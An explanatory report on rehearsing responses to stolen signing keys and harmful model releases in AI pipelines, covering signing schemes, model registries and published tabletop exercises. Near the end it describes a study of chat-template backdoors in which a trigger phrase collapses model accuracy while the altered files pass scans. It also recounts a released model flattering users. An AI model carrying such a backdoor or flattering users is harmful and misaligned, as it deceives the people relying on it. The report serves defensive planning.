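# Tabletop exercises for signing-key compromise and bad-model promotion in AI release pipelines

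## How AI releases are signed and promoted, and what a tabletop exercise is

A release pipeline is the series of systems and approvals that takes a trained AI model, or an application built around one, from the developer's machines to its users. Along the way, the developer tests the model, records approvals and attaches a digital signature, which lets other people's software confirm where a file came from. This process fails if someone else gains use of the signing key, the secret that produces the signature, and releases files under the developer's name. It also fails if the developer approves, signs and ships a harmful model. Organisations can prepare for both failures with tabletop exercises, in which the people responsible talk through what they would do. Few organisations have published exercises on exactly these events, so most of the evidence comes from real incidents.

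### From training run to users

A language model that has just finished training is a set of large files and, for now, only a candidate for release.

Developers first evaluate a candidate model. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), written after the company had to return ChatGPT to an earlier version of GPT-4o, describes how it did this at the time. Software scored each candidate on sets of test questions in mathematics, coding and chat. Experienced staff then spent time talking to it, which the company informally called "vibe checks". Safety evaluations could block a launch, though they mostly concerned direct harm by a malicious user, and OpenAI used its evaluations of hallucination and deception more to follow overall progress than to stop a release. A promising candidate then went to a small number of users in an A/B test, where some people get the new version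 and others the old, and the company compared thumbs-up rates and usage. People interpreted the results of these steps, though software produced most of the numbers.

The candidate also gets an entry in a model registry, which stores model versions and records which one the developer has approved for service. In the registry that comes with MLflow, an open-source tool for managing machine-learning work, every version has a number and a link to the training run that produced it. Staff can also attach labels to a version, such as one that marks validation as pending or approved. An "approved" label is only text showing that some person or script once considered the model validated, so it is about as trustworthy as the people and scripts that can edit it.

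Approving a model can mean changing a single field. AWS's *Update the Approval Status of a Model*, part of the documentation for Amazon's SageMaker service, describes how a developer registers a new version with the status "PendingManualApproval". A person can then change the status to "Approved" in a menu, or the developer can write code that changes it when an evaluation result is good enough. With Amazon's ready-made project templates, this change starts deployment automatically. A model can therefore be deployed without human review despite the "manual" in its initial status, and anyone with permission to edit the field can start a deployment.

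For the most capable models, developers add further human review. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy on severe risks, a Safety Advisory Group drawn from its own leaders recommends what safeguards a model needs, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees those decisions. The group can recommend approving deployment, doing more evaluation or strengthening protections, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. In May 2026, OpenAI still called the framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026). After a model is approved, a person or a program still has to make the change that releases it.

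Before that happens, the developer signs the files. *Protecting Software Integrity Through Code Signing* (Cooper, Feldman and Witte, 2018), a bulletin from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes the developer, who builds the code, from the signer, who manages the keys. The same organisation may do both. The signer checks who is requesting a signature and whether they are authorised to do so. Some systems require two or more trusted people to approve a signature. Others leave approval to software, which signs whatever the earlier steps have let through.

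Developers can sign a model before approving it for release. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), recommends signing as early as possible, ideally when training ends, because a malicious insider could alter the model between then and publication. It also describes a second signature at publication as valuable. It is hard to judge how widely developers follow this advice. NVIDIA reports in the same paper that every model it has published in its NGC catalogue since March 2025 has been signed. OpenAI and Anthropic, whose best-known models run on servers and are not distributed as files, mention no signing step in their 2025 accounts of their release processes, possibly because signing had no bearing on the faults they were explaining.

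Promotion moves a model version from candidate to live service, and it can be a very small change. In MLflow, for example, a team can give one version an alias, such as "champion", and point its live systems at that alias. When the team reassigns the alias to another version, live traffic goes to that version instead. A person or a script can make this change.

Most developers do not want to release a new model to every user at once. In a staged rollout, they send it a small share of traffic and increase that share in steps. At each step, a person or a rule in the deployment software must decide that the results look good enough to continue. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) mentions small "canary" groups that receive changes first. The stages can be short. OpenAI, for example, began rolling out its GPT-4o update on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day.

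The last stage is serving, where the pipeline extends beyond the developer's own premises. Anthropic offered its Claude models through its own interface, Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud's Vertex AI, on three makes of hardware. When it corrected a routing fault in September 2025, the fix had reached its own platform and Google's by the 16th and Amazon's by the 18th. Cloud partners are a separate problem partly because of how they hold the model. *Data protection*, a page in AWS's Bedrock documentation, says that after a developer delivers a model, Amazon makes a deep copy of the developer's software in accounts the developer cannot enter. Each developer has one such account per region and cannot read the logs there either. A developer that wants to remove a model from Bedrock therefore depends on Amazon's systems and staff as well as its own.

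### What a signature proves

A digital signature starts with a hash, a short string of characters that a standard calculation produces from a file. Changing even one character of the file changes the hash. The developer holds a pair of keys, which are very large, mathematically linked numbers. It keeps the private key, also called the signing key, secret and uses it to turn the hash into a signature. It publishes the public key so that anyone can check that the signature fits the file and could only have been made with the matching private key. The public key can't be used to make signatures.

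A certificate shows who owns the keys. As Cooper and colleagues explain, the signer sends its public key to a certification authority, an organization that confirms identities, and the authority returns a signed document that ties the key to the signer's name. Computers come with a stored list of trusted authorities. When a user opens a downloaded application, the operating system recomputes the hash, checks the signature with the public key, and checks that the certificate leads back to an authority on its list. The software makes these checks and accepts or rejects the file without human involvement.

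Signing has to be adapted slightly for models because a model is seldom one file. It may include weights (the numbers that training produces), configuration files and a tokenizer, which cuts text into pieces for the model. Separate signatures for each part could get out of sync, so CoSAI recommends putting one signature on a manifest, a list of the hashes of all the files. The software that loads the model recomputes every hash, and the signature is invalid if any hash differs from the list.

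A signature can also cover a statement about the model. A provenance attestation, for example, is a signed statement of how, where and from what the developer built an artifact. A developer can sign a test score in the same way. The signature proves who made the statement, but not that it is true. A recipient who finds that the statement is false can only trust the signer less in future.

Signing a model has no effect unless somebody checks the signature. In *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*, which introduced a free tool for signing models, Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025) recommend checking it when someone uploads the model to a public hub, selects it for deployment in an application, or uses it to build another model. CoSAI also recommends a check immediately before the model loads into memory. People who use a hosted model over the internet never hold the file, so they can't check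 it themselves. The developer and its cloud partner have to do all the checking on their own servers.

Developers sign both applications and models, often with different keys because the requirements differ. For a user's operating system to accept an application without a warning, the application's certificate must come from an authority that the operating system already trusts. Model files have no such fixed requirement, and the tool from Maruseac and colleagues accepts short-lived certificates, self-signed certificates, or a key pair with no certificate. What a thief gains depends heavily on which of these schemes the developer uses.

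### Two failures that pass the check

Cooper and colleagues write that a signature identifies who controlled the code when it was signed. Strictly, a signature identifies a key, and we can infer that the developer signed only if nobody else can use that key. In the first failure, signing-key compromise, somebody else can use it and produce a valid signature.

Suppose a fictional company, Larkfield, makes a desktop assistant. An intruder copies the private key from one of Larkfield's build machines, adds code to the latest version of the assistant that sends users' documents to a server abroad, and signs the result. A user downloads it from a convincing website. The operating system computes the file's hash, which matches the signature because the intruder signed the altered file, and confirms that the certificate is Larkfield's. The application opens even though every step of the check worked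 correctly.

The intruder could have done the same without a copy of the key, using either access to the system that signs on request or a certificate that an authority had wrongly issued in Larkfield's name.

In the second failure, bad-model promotion, the developer really did sign the model, but the model itself is harmful. Suppose Larkfield also runs a model that answers questions about medicines. A new version scores better than the old one on every test, so the company approves, signs and promotes it. None of the tests included questions about doses for small children, which the new version often gets wrong. Each server verifies the signature before loading the model, and the check passes every time because the files are exactly the ones Larkfield meant to release. CoSAI acknowledges in its case for signing that a signature does not in itself guarantee a model's performance, fairness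 or robustness.

The GPT-4o update was a real case of this kind. The model flattered users, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger. It was a genuine OpenAI release that had gone through the evaluations and a human launch decision.

The two failures differ in who made the signature, and either can involve malice. If a disgruntled employee tampers with the weights before Larkfield signs them, the failure is still bad-model promotion, because the company itself signed and promoted the result. Cooper and colleagues make the same distinction in their list of threats to code signing, which has separate entries for theft of the private key and the signing of unauthorised or malicious code.

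The two failures need different remedies. For the forged assistant, Larkfield needs revocation, which means getting verifiers everywhere to stop trusting the key or the certificate. Restoring an earlier model on its own servers would not help people who have already installed the forgery. For the bad medicines model, Larkfield needs a rollback, which returns live traffic to an earlier version. Revoking the key would at best stop that model from loading, along with every sound model signed with the same key. A team that misidentifies the failure can lose hours on the wrong remedy, and the evidence available in the first hour may not show which failure it is.

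### Tabletop exercises and functional drills

The standard vocabulary for rehearsing such events comes from another NIST document, Special Publication 800-84, *Guide to Test, Training, and Exercise Programs for IT Plans and Capabilities* (Grance, Nolan and colleagues, 2006). The guide mainly distinguishes exercises based on discussion from those based on operation. In a tabletop exercise, people with duties under a plan meet in a room, and a facilitator presents a scenario and asks what they would do. Nobody touches any equipment, and the exercise typically takes two to eight hours. In a functional exercise, people carry out their duties in a simulated version of their working environment. This can take from several hours to several days.

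*Exercise Descriptions*, from the US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), defines a drill as a supervised activity that usually validates one specific function within one organisation. In an AI release pipeline, that function could be revoking a certificate or rolling back a model. A functional drill is an exercise in which people operate the real systems or duplicates of them, for one task or a whole response.

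Tabletop exercises and functional drills find different faults. A tabletop exercise can reveal that the head of security and the head of infrastructure each believe the other has the authority to revoke the key. But it cannot detect a broken revocation script, because participants only say they would run the script, and the discussion assumes it works. A functional drill would find the broken script within minutes, but it takes more work to prepare, and confusion about who is in charge is better discovered beforehand. This is one reason to follow the advice of Grance and colleagues and hold tabletop exercises first.

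An inject is new information that the facilitator gives participants during the exercise. The example in the NIST guide is a message that the vehicle carrying the backup tapes is stuck in traffic and will arrive three hours late. For Larkfield, it might be a note to the head of customer support, forty minutes in, that a customer has found a signed installer that Larkfield never built. Each inject should force a decision or action that the exercise is meant to examine.

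The after-action report is the written record of what the exercise showed. As Grance and colleagues describe it, the report contains findings and recommendations, and the person in charge of the plan may then assign tasks. For a release pipeline, the report should also state who must fix what and by when, since a problem that nobody is assigned to fix is likely to turn up again at the next exercise.

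Their guide covers only exercises within a single organisation, so it fits AI releases imperfectly. Larkfield cannot revoke a certificate without the authority that issued it, and it cannot remove its model from Bedrock without Amazon. If only Larkfield's own staff take part in an exercise, they have to guess how quickly those other parties would respond.

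## How the exercises are run, and what published ones show

Suppose Larkfield, the fictional company with the desktop assistant and the medicines model, decides to hold a tabletop exercise. Grance and colleagues advise starting to plan at least a month ahead for a simple exercise and three months ahead for a large one, and they expect design to take most of that time. They also advise training people in their duties beforehand. An engineer who has never read the revocation plan can't say much about whether it would work.

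### Choosing the decisions and the players

The planners first choose which decisions to test. Grance and colleagues give every tabletop exercise the same general objectives: to check the content of the plan, people's roles under it, and how they depend on each other. Those objectives are too general to build a scenario on, so Larkfield would do better with questions that have a definite answer. Who can order the revocation of the signing certificate, and who can do it when that person is unreachable? Can the engineer on call halt a staged rollout without asking a manager? Whom would Larkfield phone at Amazon about a faulty model on Bedrock?

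*How to create a Table Top Exercise for Cyber Incident Responders* describes how the security consultancy ControlPlane designed an exercise in 2024 for the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body that works on the security of open source software. The staff drafted and scrapped numerous scenarios because they had started inventing them before agreeing where the exercise should end up. The paper's first lesson for others is to set the scope as soon as possible.

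The planners should also decide beforehand how they will judge the result, so that the note-taker knows what to record. For Larkfield, one criterion might be that within twenty minutes the group names one person who can order revocation, and that this person agrees. Without such criteria, an after-action report can easily contain little more than participants' opinion that the discussion was useful.

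The players are the people with duties under the plan. Grance and colleagues recommend that senior managers and operational staff hold separate exercises at first, because their responsibilities differ. Managers spend two to four hours on questions about decisions and oversight, while operational staff spend two to eight hours on procedures. The two groups then hold a combined exercise to check the coordination between them. An AI developer probably shouldn't wait long to hold the combined exercise, because executives may decide to withdraw a model and leave engineers to carry it out, and separate sessions can't test whether the instruction would reach the engineers.

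A facilitator and a data collector, who takes notes, run the exercise. Both need to know the plan thoroughly and should read the results of earlier exercises before they start. For functional exercises, Grance and colleagues add "simulators", who play the people and organisations that aren't taking part. Larkfield could have a simulator play the certification authority in its tabletop, though this is a weak substitute for inviting the authority itself.

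### Writing the scenario and injects

A short scenario often works better than a long one. Grance and colleagues warn that players who receive pages of detail tend to spend their time looking for flaws in the story.

ControlPlane found it easiest to begin with the technical side. Its staff worked out an attack in eight stages, matched each stage to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods, and noted what traces the attack would leave. In their scenario, an attacker hides a backdoor in the test suite of a popular open-source tool, assuming that nobody checks test suites for security. The staff then wrote the discussion in reverse order, because defenders usually see the last stages of an attack first and have to work back to its origin. Larkfield's planners could do the same. They would write down for themselves how the intruder reached the signing system and what he signed,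 then have the players start with a puzzled customer.

ControlPlane also advises against worrying about whether the attack would work in every detail. Defenders tend to object that a measure they installed would stop the attacker, and ControlPlane's answer is to assume that the attacker got in anyway. This is sensible for an exercise on revocation, because players who spend the first hour proving that the key could never leave its hardware aren't practising revocation. But sometimes the objection is correct, and a scenario that misdescribes the signing system will train people in the wrong response. The data collector should write the objection down for someone to check afterwards, and the facilitator should move on.

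HailBytes' *BCP/DR Tabletop Exercise* (2026) contains a complete script, with written injects, for a compromised release pipeline. HailBytes is a small security vendor, and one of the exercise's three players is its chief executive, chief technology officer and head of security. An outside firm facilitates.

The scenario opens at 10:14 on a Tuesday, when a customer emails to say that the signature on HailBytes' latest software image is valid, but the certificate names a build process they don't recognise. Five minutes into the exercise, the players learn that the image came from a colleague's unfinished branch of the code. At 35 minutes, they learn that the changes consist of about 200 lines that plausibly improve performance and one line that switches off a security check. This could be a disguised attack or a colleague's carelessness. At 70 minutes, a cloud machine is halfway through building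 another product from the suspect image, and the players must decide whether to shut the machine down or keep it as evidence.

Every inject comes with questions, and several include some version of "Who decides?" The facts stay ambiguous for most of the 90 minutes, so the players have to contain the problem before they know what it is. Both features are worth copying. The script also contradicts itself, because the customer's signature check succeeds at the start but a question at the end refers to its failure. Players who sign software for a living will notice that and argue about it, so it is worth having a technical colleague read the draft of an exercise. HailBytes scheduled the first run for the third quarter of 2026, so the script is useful as an example of how to write an exercise but contains no results from running one.

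### On the day, and afterwards

Grance and colleagues suggest seating people away from their own teammates, which encourages them to think independently and hear from other parts of the organisation. The facilitator explains the scope, walks the players through the scenario and asks a first question that calls for a decision. After that, the players should do most of the talking. The facilitator steps in when they stall or get stuck on details of the story, or when the next inject is due.

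HailBytes wants the data collector to record the order of decisions, who was responsible for each one, any disagreements, and any moment when a player did not know what to do. It also lets players use their own laptops, with read-only access to the real systems, so a player who believes a colleague holds the password for removing an image can check.

The debrief follows immediately, while people still remember what confused them. The facilitator asks where the players think they did well, where they need training and which parts of the plan need to change. The answers go into the after-action report. HailBytes requires an owner and a target date for every gap, and its chief executive must write up the lessons in 500 words within five working days.

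How often to run an exercise depends on how fast the pipeline changes. Grance and colleagues cite a rule requiring US federal agencies to exercise or test their incident response at least once a year, and they recommend a new exercise after an organisational change or an update to the plan. An AI developer that adds a cloud partner or changes how it signs models has made such a change, even if nobody has updated the written plan.

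### What open-source projects found

The published exercises closest to release pipelines concern open-source software. In March 2024 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) ran one for open-source leaders, government agencies and companies. In the scenario, a vulnerability in an open-source build toolchain, the programs that turn source code into finished software, affected critical infrastructure. The available fixes would have removed some of the software's functions, and someone was also targeting its volunteer maintainers.

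OpenSSF reported that the groups found larger projects often had a way to receive vulnerability reports, but in many cases the organisations using the software did not know how to find it. Projects were also often less prepared for the rare case in which the only fix is to remove a function, because they can normally repair a fault without users losing anything. This second finding matters for AI developers because withdrawing a model that has no equivalent resembles removing a function, while a rollback resembles an ordinary repair, since users still have a model afterwards. A team that has only practised rollback may have no plan for withdrawing a model.

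CISA ran another exercise in Denver for 30 members, officers and contributors of the Apache Software Foundation, which oversees many widely used open-source projects. Proffitt, the foundation's head of marketing, writes in *CISA Tabletop Exercise Tests Open Source Security Response Procedures* that the players sat in groups with mixed expertise and responded to events spread over several simulated weeks. They had to manage their own repair and release processes while handling outside pressure, and it became clear almost at once that the normal rules would sometimes not apply. Proffitt doesn't describe the scenario, so we don't know which rules those were. The account still suggests a reason to include outside pressure, such as calls from a government agency, because an exercise that gives everyone time to follow the release procedure doesn't test whether they would follow it under that pressure.

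OpenSSF's own exercise, which ControlPlane designed, took place in Seattle on 15 April 2024 and lasted 90 minutes. Panellists first played roles such as a maintainer, a software registry operator and a user of the software, then held a post-mortem discussion. Anyone attending the event could watch. The goals listed in OpenSSF's *SOSS Community Day North America* included giving others a template, teaching developers about security and demonstrating how OpenSSF's own technologies could help. These goals are reasonable for a conference, but panellists in front of an audience have little incentive to admit that they don't know what to do. ControlPlane describes how its staff built the exercise but gives no findings about how the panel performed. OpenSSF used much the same format again in 2025.

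### Exercises on AI incidents

CISA held the US government's first AI security exercise with industry, which MeriTalk dates to 13 June 2024. More than 50 experts met for four hours at a Microsoft office in Reston, Virginia. According to CISA, participants included OpenAI, Microsoft, NVIDIA, Amazon Web Services, the FBI and the National Security Agency. The exercise therefore included both a model developer and a cloud company that hosts other developers' models.

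The public results are limited. CISA announced only that the exercise simulated a cybersecurity incident involving an AI-enabled system. Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* quotes participants in general terms. An official said the exercise had helped CISA work out whom to contact in the private sector during an AI incident, and had helped companies work out whom to contact in government. This is a real but modest gain. The exercise had more than 50 participants and lasted 240 minutes, so each person would have had less than five minutes to speak unless they split into groups.

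A second exercise brought in companies that use AI in critical infrastructure and tested a draft of CISA's AI Security Incident Collaboration Playbook, a guide to how companies and government should work together in such incidents. CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* offers scenario material from the exercises and lists their aims. Most concern information sharing, and the rest concern companies' response procedures and plans. Neither that summary nor CISA's announcement of the first exercise mentions signing keys or the approval of a model for release.

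josephtlucas, in *Thoughts*, a blog post about the CISA exercise, praises how the agency ran it but criticises "information sharing" as too broad a problem. There are many kinds of information and many possible pairs of sharer and recipient, and the post recommends asking what specific problem each party has that more sharing would solve. This is good advice for Larkfield too. "Keep Amazon informed" is hard to test. "Send Amazon's on-call team the hash of the bad model within thirty minutes" is easy to test, and someone will immediately ask who has the on-call team's number.

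RAND, a research organisation, has published more about what its players struggled with. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three exercises, one each in Germany, the Netherlands and France. Fifteen to twenty senior officials played cabinet ministers in each. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional AI model with government backing, for large-scale cyberattacks. A competitor then appeared in the second turn with equal capabilities, few safeguards and open weights, meaning anyone could download and run it. The government had some leverage over FlowGPT's developer but none over the competitor.

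The players had no agreed thresholds for a national crisis, so they debated what they were facing when they should have been responding. They also couldn't independently assess the model and had to rely on what its developer chose to tell them. Something similar could easily happen inside a company. If Larkfield hasn't decided how many wrong answers about children's doses justify a rollback, its staff will debate the number during the incident, and the team that built the model will supply most of the facts. This is an inference, because the players were ministers rather than engineers, the FlowGPT scenario involved criminal misuse, and the officials had no signing key to revoke or model registry to correct.

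In-Q-Tel, a non-profit investor that works with US intelligence agencies, has come closer to the problem of a harmful model already in service. *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (Brennen, 2026) describes a 60-minute role-play in which a data scientist discovers bias in a deepfake detector that officials are relying on to judge whether a video with grave geopolitical consequences is genuine. No attacker is involved, and the tool's own staff have to decide how to respond. Brennen reports no results from the role-play, but concludes from In-Q-Tel's wider work that every AI system needs a short-term containment plan before deployment. It can take weeks to understand why an AI system failed, and the plan covers what to do with the system until then. An exercise could test the plan directly if the facilitator never revealed the cause of the failure.

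Scenarios without an attacker deserve a larger share of the exercises. In-Q-Tel and a partner analysed 169 publicly reported AI incidents from 1988 to 2021, and Brennen reports that 95% were unintentional. The figure is old and comes from media reports, which may miss attacks that companies kept quiet, but only a very large bias could hide enough attacks to make them the majority.

Official guidance doesn't yet help much with bad-model promotion. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), presented at a workshop in May 2026, sets out NIST's proposal for two separate lines of work, one on attacks against AI systems and one on misuse and malfunction. Bad-model promotion falls under both, since tampering by an insider belongs to the first and a gap in the tests to the second. The people who take the model down may not know the cause for days, so they need a first response that suits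 either.

### The missing reports

Very little is public about exercises on signing-key compromise or bad-model promotion. General web searches on AI tabletop exercises turn up no after-action report from an AI developer, and neither does a search for exercises on key compromise in Sigstore, a free signing service for open-source software. Developers may well hold such exercises and keep the results private. They would have good reason to, because a report showing that nobody at the company can revoke a key on a Sunday would help an attacker.

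Other organisations do publish after-action reports. CISA's *Cyber Storm IX* (2024) covers a national cyber exercise and is marked as free for anyone to share. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) covers four runs of a RAND scenario about advanced AI in which the players acted as a committee of the US National Security Council. Neither describes a company's own release process, and a company would have more to lose by publishing such a report. But a developer could leave out names and system details and still say how long its staff took to agree on who was in charge.

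### Whether talking through a response proves anything

The obvious objection to tabletop exercises is that people only talk. The HailBytes script unintentionally illustrates this. One of its closing questions is how long it took to remove the bad image from the public registry, which nobody can answer because nobody removes anything in a verbal exercise. Another is how much time passed between the image's publication and the customer's email, an interval the scriptwriter set at 42 minutes.

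Grance and colleagues use tabletop exercises to check the plan and people's roles, and leave checking the systems themselves to functional exercises and tests. They reserve the word "test" for events that measure whether a system works, in conditions as close to normal operation as possible. One of their examples is cutting the power to a system.

That division of labour is a good reply, within limits. The officials in RAND's exercises had no agreed threshold for action, which a drill of a rollback script would not have revealed. Even a perfectly working revocation tool would not have helped CISA find out whom to call at a model developer.

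Even on questions of authority, participants' answers can be misleading. A head of security who says during an exercise that she would revoke the certificate at once may hesitate in a real incident at three in the morning, when revocation might stop thousands of customers from opening the application. The facilitator can reduce this problem by asking when she last revoked a certificate, whether she has the access right now, and whether she would still do it if the chief executive were unreachable.

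Published accounts offer little evidence on whether exercises improve performance in a real incident. They mostly report what participants felt they had gained. CISA's *Lessons from XZ Utils* comes closest to a real case. Shortly after the agency's March 2024 exercise, the open-source community had to respond to a backdoor that someone had hidden in XZ Utils, a widely used compression tool. Participants had said the exercise taught them more about how CISA could help coordinate a response, and the agency noted how soon those lessons applied. The anecdote is encouraging, but we can't tell whether the same people would have done just as well without the exercise.

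Properly testing whether tabletop exercises make revocation faster would require randomly assigning similar teams to hold one or not, then timing both groups in an unannounced drill. None of these accounts includes anything like that, so a developer shouldn't promise its board that a tabletop exercise will speed up revocation.

The more modest claim that exercises reveal faults needs no control group. If an exercise shows that staff are confused about who can revoke the key, the company can fix that fault whether or not exercises improve performance on average. Finding it is well worth a few hours of staff time.

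The discussion can also help the company plan its drills. Whenever a player says a system will do something, the data collector can note the claim and whether anyone in the room has seen it happen. If a Larkfield engineer says the old medicines model can be live again in ten minutes, and nobody present has tried it, that claim should go at the top of the list for the next functional drill.

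## What a stolen signing key allows under different signing schemes

Players in an exercise on signing-key compromise will ask early on what the intruder has, and the answer depends on how the developer signs. An intruder who copied a key last year is in a much stronger position than one who spent an hour on a machine with permission to use a key. The planners therefore have to understand their own signing scheme before they write the scenario.

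Four arrangements are worth comparing.

| Arrangement | What the thief takes | What the thief can then do | What evidence remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| One long-lived key in a file | A copy of the key | Sign anything, anywhere, until verifiers stop trusting the key | Perhaps a trace of the copying, but none of the signing |
| A key inside a hardware module | Access to the module | Sign anything while the access lasts | A record of signing requests, if the developer keeps one |
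| Short-lived certificates and a public log (Sigstore) | A login, or control of an automated job | Sign as that login or job while the access lasts | A public entry for every signature |
| Several keys with separate roles and a threshold (The Update Framework) | One or more of the keys | Little with one key, anything with enough of the right ones | Signed lists of files that identify the keys the thief used |

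### One long-lived key

The intruder who forged Larkfield's assistant copied a private key from a build machine. Because the original key stayed in place, Larkfield's own releases continued as normal and nobody had a reason to look. The intruder can sign with the copy on his own laptop, even years later, as long as verifiers still trust the key. Larkfield may find a log entry showing that someone read the key file, but it has no record of what he signed on his laptop.

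Larkfield's staff therefore cannot tell how many forgeries exist. They can check whether a particular file is theirs, but only if the company has kept the hash of everything it ever signed. A facilitator can easily test whether the players can do this check by giving them the hash of a suspicious installer and asking whether Larkfield made it.

A stolen key is even harder to deal with if it has no certificate, which OpenSSF's model-signing tool allows. The key has no expiry date and no authority can revoke it, so the developer has to contact everyone who stored the public key.

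CoSAI cites the risk of leaks as a reason to move away from long-lived keys, with the SolarWinds attack as an example. The example is doubtful. In the usual account, the attackers altered the software while SolarWinds was building it and SolarWinds signed the result itself, so better protection for the key would not have helped.

### A key that cannot leave its hardware

A hardware security module is a device that creates a private key internally and never releases it. Software sends the device a hash and gets back a signature. If Larkfield used one, the intruder could not have copied the key.

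An intruder who controls the build system can use the signing key without removing it from its hardware module. The module signs any hash that arrives with the right credentials, which the build system must have to do its job. The intruder can therefore submit the hash of an altered installer and receive a signature that no user can distinguish from a real one. Players who object that the key can't leave its hardware are correct, but they underestimate the risk.

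The hardware does help in two ways. Larkfield can end the intruder's access to the key by cutting off the account he was using, whereas it can't retrieve a copied key. It can also log every signing request. If the log includes the hash of each file that the module signed last week, the company can compare those hashes with its actual releases and treat any unmatched file as suspect. The log has to go to a system that the build machine can't alter, or the intruder may delete his own entries.

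The hardware module limits how many signatures an attacker can forge, and a good log identifies them, but files he signed before losing access stay valid. In an exercise, the players should have to produce the list of last week's signatures. If nobody has turned on logging, the module is not much better than a key stored in a file for working out what happened.

### Short-lived certificates and a public log

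Sigstore eliminates the long-lived signing key, and its *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes how this works for a model. When training ends, the training job proves its identity to Sigstore's certificate authority with a token from a login provider. The authority issues a certificate that ties a key to that identity and lasts just long enough to sign one model. The signature and certificate go into a transparency log, a public record that people can add to but can't edit undetected. Anyone who checks the model must specify the identity and login provider they expect.

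Keyless signing leaves no long-lived key to steal, so an attacker targets an employee's login or the release job instead. Which one they need depends on the identity that verifiers accept. If verifiers accept a signature from any Larkfield employee, one compromised account is enough, but if they accept only the release job's signature, the attacker has to compromise that job.

Sigstore is designed so that people can verify a model even after its short-lived signing certificate has expired, because the log proves that the certificate was valid at the time of signing. This is essential for legitimate models, which may be in use for years. It also means that a forgery from a ten-minute break-in will keep passing verification until somebody tells verifiers to reject it.

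A dishonest employee can pass off a model as an official release, and its signature will pass verification. Sigstore's claim that monitoring the log prevents this is too strong. If verifiers require proof of a log entry, the employee can't keep the signature secret. That is an advantage over a copied key, but only if somebody is monitoring the log.

### Several keys and a threshold

The Update Framework, a free design for software updates, assumes that thieves will eventually steal a key, and limits what each key can do by dividing signing into four roles. Root keys sign the list of other trusted keys. Targets keys sign the hashes of the files that users may install. A snapshot key signs a statement of which lists belong together. A timestamp key signs a short-lived statement of which snapshot is the latest, so that users' software can detect when someone is withholding an update.

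A thief with only the timestamp key can hold users on an old version for a while if he also controls the server or network they download from. To give them a malicious file, he needs the targets, snapshot and timestamp keys. The snapshot and timestamp keys are usually kept on a server because they sign so often, so in practice the targets keys are the obstacle. Root keys are the most valuable, since whoever controls enough of them can appoint new keys for every other role. The design calls for keeping them offline.

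Each role can have several keys and a threshold, which is the number of keys that must sign. Larkfield might give three engineers one targets key each and require two signatures for every release.

Suppose each key has a 5% chance of theft in a given year, and that the thefts are independent, meaning that the loss of one key makes the loss of another no more likely. The 5% is an illustration, not an estimate. If Larkfield relies on one key, its protection fails 5% of the time. Under the two-of-three rule, it fails only if thieves get at least two keys:

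- exactly two keys: 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 = 0.007125
- all three keys: 0.05³ = 0.000125

The first line is multiplied by 3 because three different pairs of keys could go missing. The total is 0.00725, or 0.725% a year, about a seventh of the risk with one key.

The improvement comes from the threshold, not the number of keys. If any one of the three engineers could sign alone, the chance of at least one key being stolen would be 1 − 0.95³, or 14.3%, nearly three times the risk with a single key. Requiring all three signatures would cut the risk to 0.0125%, but one lost key could then stop every release. Requiring two of the three signatures is a reasonable compromise.

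The calculation no longer holds if the keys are kept together. Suppose Larkfield puts all three in one repository, or in its build system's password store, so that a script can add the two required signatures automatically. Anyone who breaks into that system gets every key. If the chance of a break-in is 5% a year, the chance that the two-of-three rule fails is also 5% a year, the same as with a single key stored there.

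Even partial overlap can greatly increase the risk of failure without making any single key easier to steal. If each key's yearly risk stays at 5%, but part of it comes from a 2% chance of a break-in that exposes all three keys, each key's independent risk is about 3.1%. The rule then fails 2% of the time through the shared break-in and about another 0.3% through separate thefts. The total of 2.3% is more than three times the figure for independent keys.

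Overlapping access to keys can be hard to see. For example, three engineers may keep their keys on separate laptops while one administrator can reset all three logins. Participants in the exercise could look for any single person or system able to reach two of the keys.

Separate keys can also fail to stop an attack if their holders all rely on the same build system to identify what they are signing. An intruder who alters the file before anyone computes its hash will get valid signatures from two honest engineers. For ordinary software, the engineers can guard against this by building the program on separate machines and comparing the results. Retraining a large model to check a hash is impractical, so the nearest equivalent is to check the files against a signature that the training job made when it finished, on a system the release team doesn't control.

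### A signature over the whole model

Under all four arrangements, the attacker needs a valid signature unless signing never covered the file he wants to change.

*An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) explains that the specification aims to close this gap by treating a model as one unit. If Larkfield's medicines model consists of four weight files, a configuration file, a tokenizer and a chat template, the signed manifest lists the hashes of all seven. Editing the template alone then makes the whole model fail the check. The signature goes into a separate file, so the model doesn't change. The specification leaves the choice of keys and certificates to the developer, and what a thief would have to steal depends on that choice.

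Verifiers can still undo this protection. CoSAI notes that separate hashes let people check only the files they use, which saves time when a hub stores the same model in several formats. This is safe only if the loading software never reads a file that the check skipped. A file added after signing poses a similar problem because the manifest has no hash to check it against. CoSAI suggests that model hubs could reject such additions, and Larkfield's own servers should do the same.

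The neglected files matter because an attacker can use them to plant a backdoor. One such file, the chat template, is a small program that arranges a conversation into the format the model expects, and it runs on every request. In *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) altered the templates of eighteen open models and left the weights unchanged. The models behaved normally unless a request contained a chosen phrase, in which case their factual accuracy fell from 90% to 15% on average. The altered files passed every automated security scan on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing open models.

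Fogel and colleagues used a format that packs the template and the weights into one file, so a signature over that file would have covered both, while a check on the weights alone would have passed. But developers typically publish the full-size model, and volunteers produce many of the compressed copies that people run. Compression changes the hashes, so the developer's signature doesn't apply to the compressed copy. The volunteer would have to sign it, and users would have to decide whether to trust the volunteer.

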